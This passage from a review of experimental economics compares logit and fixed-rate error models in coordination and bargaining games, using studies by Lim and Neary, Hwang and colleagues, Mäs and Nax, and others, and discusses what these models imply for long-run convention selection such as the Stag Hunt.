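Mäs and Nax find that people do make logit errors, since subjects deviated from their best response less often when it meant giving up more payoff. Hwang and colleagues find more errors among subjects whose best response had a lower expected payoff. In their game a mismatch pays nothing, so once everyone has settled on a contract, a subject who deviates gives up the whole payoff of the best response. The pattern holds in both populations, and a regression on payoff differences that allows for a decline in errors over time also supports it.

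Lim and Neary's results are harder to interpret. They regress errors on the payoff of the best response and the payoff of the alternative. Under logit, errors should become rarer as the best response's payoff rises and more common as the alternative's payoff rises. Across all sessions, only the first effect is present, and no single session shows both at a statistically significant level. Lim and Neary conclude that errors depend on the best response's payoff but not on the alternative's, which contradicts logit.

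The game makes these two effects hard to separate. Each additional subject who chooses $a$ raises the payoff to $a$ and lowers the payoff to $b$ by fixed amounts. Among members of one group with the same best response, one payoff therefore determines the other, and a higher payoff to the best response always means a larger loss from deviating. The regression can separate the effects only by comparing groups and conventions, which may differ in other ways that affect errors. Hwang and colleagues, who include Lim and Neary, themselves cite the earlier experiment as evidence that errors depend on payoffs.

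We can still make a rough check of the exponential form. In the second of Lim and Neary's three games, the populations eventually settled on $a$, where an error lowers the payoff by 0.58 for members of the group that prefers $a$ and by 0.29 for members of the other group. When $a$ was the best response, the first group erred in 1.4 per cent of choices and the second in 18.4 per cent. Under logit with a common noise level, halving the loss replaces the odds against an error with their square root. The first group's odds were about 71 to 1, so the second group's should be about 8.5 to 1, an error rate of about 11 per cent. The second group did err more often, as logit predicts, but its observed rate is much higher than 11 per cent. The check treats losses as constant, although they were smaller in rounds when fewer subjects chose $a$, so it cannot rule out logit by itself.

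Lim and Neary also work out which convention each error rule would select. In their third game, mutations select $a$ and logit selects $b$, and the populations settled on $a$. This is weak evidence for mutations, because 200 rounds are too few to show how much time play spends at each convention in the long run, and the outcome may depend heavily on where play began.

### Errors with a direction

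Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on current payoffs, so the rule makes no distinction between a slip and an attempt to change the convention. The contract game separates the two because, when everyone has settled on a contract, all four alternatives pay nothing and logit agents would choose each equally often. Hwang and colleagues call a deviation intentional if the subject asks for at least as much as the best response would give. By this definition, 844 of 1,012 deviations were intentional. In one population, subjects whose best response was the middle contract asked for more in 94 per cent of their deviations, compared with the 50 per cent expected if errors were equally likely. In the other population, the figure for the same contract was only 41 per cent, so the bias was not universal.

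Lim and Neary observe a similar pattern. When $a$ was the best response, subjects who preferred $b$ erred far more often than subjects who preferred $a$, and the reverse held when $b$ was the best response. Logit predicts part of this difference, because dissatisfied subjects also lose less by deviating. But in exit surveys, some subjects said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state.

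With more than two strategies, the direction of errors can change the long-run prediction as much as their cost does. In a large population with many possible contracts, Hwang and colleagues obtain a different way of dividing the gains for each combination:

| | Errors in any direction | Only errors that ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed error rate** | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: both sides get the same fraction of the most they could get | Nash solution: the product of the two payoffs is as large as possible |
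| **Logit errors** | A new "Logit bargaining solution" | Egalitarian solution: both sides get the same payoff |

The results in the first row come from earlier work by Young and by Suresh Naidu, Hwang and Samuel Bowles. In the last case, the easiest way to upset a convention is for agents on one side to ask for slightly more. The other side gives in once about half of those agents do so. This fraction is nearly the same whichever side asks, but the two sides differ in what an agent loses by making the error, which is its current payoff. Agents on the poorer side have less to lose, so they err more often. The most stable convention therefore makes the poorer side as well off as possible, which means equal payoffs.

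Hwang and colleagues consider equal division the most likely long-run norm, because their subjects' errors depended on payoffs and were mostly demands for more. Three of the five sessions settled on the Nash contract and only one on the egalitarian contract, but they point out that the contract a session reaches first is no evidence about the long run.

### Errors that persist

A logit agent's chance of an error depends on the current state, not on its own past errors. In Lim and Neary's three games, subjects who had just erred erred again 46 to 56 per cent of the time, while subjects who had just best responded erred 3 to 4 per cent of the time. Errors also became less common over the 200 rounds. Mäs and Nax find little evidence that errors cluster in time. They do find that some people err more than others, and that errors vary with past payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error.

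Differences between people can produce some of the persistence, because a subject who has just erred is more likely to be error-prone. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that logit agents can persistently fail to coordinate at moderate noise if their noise levels differ. If their noise levels were equal, persistent miscoordination would require implausibly high noise.

A person's noise level may not be fixed either. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) had subjects play coordination games with payoffs drawn from a narrower or a wider range. Subjects coordinated more often when the range was narrower, as the theory predicts for people who divide limited attention among the games they expect to play. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. A noise level estimated in one setting may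 therefore not carry over to another, even when the game is the same.

### Do simple noise models predict group behaviour?

A model can describe individual errors wrongly and still predict what a population does. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) reports two network experiments in which 96 per cent of choices were best responses. The best-response model without errors still failed to predict the collective outcomes, and adding random errors greatly improved its predictions.

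Mäs and Helbing use a ring of 20 players to show why errors can matter. Each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side, and favourite colours alternate round the ring. Players earn 1 for each neighbour with the same colour and 1 for choosing their favourite. If everyone chooses their favourite, each player earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching, so players who make no errors never switch. But if the players immediately to the left and right of one player both switch to that player's colour at the same time, their neighbours follow, and the colour spreads round the whole ring. If the reward for the favourite colour is 3 instead of 1, the same two errors have no lasting effect. The model with errors correctly predicted when errors would matter in the experiments. Mäs and Helbing also found that errors with a pattern can lead to very different outcomes from random ones.

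*An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* comes closest to a test of the potential itself. In its two-person games, each player chooses an effort, receives the lower of the two efforts and pays $c$ per unit of their own. Any common effort is an equilibrium when $c$ is between 0 and 1, so the set of equilibria does not depend on $c$ within that range. The game's potential is the lower effort minus $c$ times the sum of the efforts. At a common effort $e$ this equals $(1 - 2c)e$, which is largest at the highest effort when $c$ is below one half and at the lowest effort when $c$ is above one half. In the experiment, effort fell as $c$ rose. Average behaviour in the final periods fitted an equilibrium that has a single noise parameter and maximises a "stochastic potential function", the counterpart of the logit potential.

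### The exponential form and the weaker claim

There is fairly good evidence that people make an error less often when it would lose them more payoff, and a fixed mutation rate fits the evidence poorly. For the nonlinear Stag Hunt, this is a reason to distrust the fixed-rate prediction of Hare when $s$ is just below 8. It does not settle the prediction when $s$ is between 5.37 and 6, where logit selects Hare and probit selects Stag. Settling that would require measuring how fast errors disappear as the loss grows, over a wide range of losses. These experiments do not establish whether the log-probability of an error falls linearly with the loss, as in logit, or quadratically, as in probit.

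In the ordinary Stag Hunt, the long-run prediction depends on the direction of errors but not on the shape of the cost function. Everyone prefers all-Stag, so people who deviate to improve the convention would switch from Hare to Stag and never the reverse. The prediction would then be all-Stag, even though Hare is risk-dominant. A partial bias would have to be strong to have this effect. At $\eta = 0.25$ in a large population, it would have to make errors away from Stag several hundred times rarer than under logit, with errors away from Hare unchanged.

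*Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports an experiment in which experienced subjects coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, although the other was risk-dominant. Their reactions to deviations from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance.
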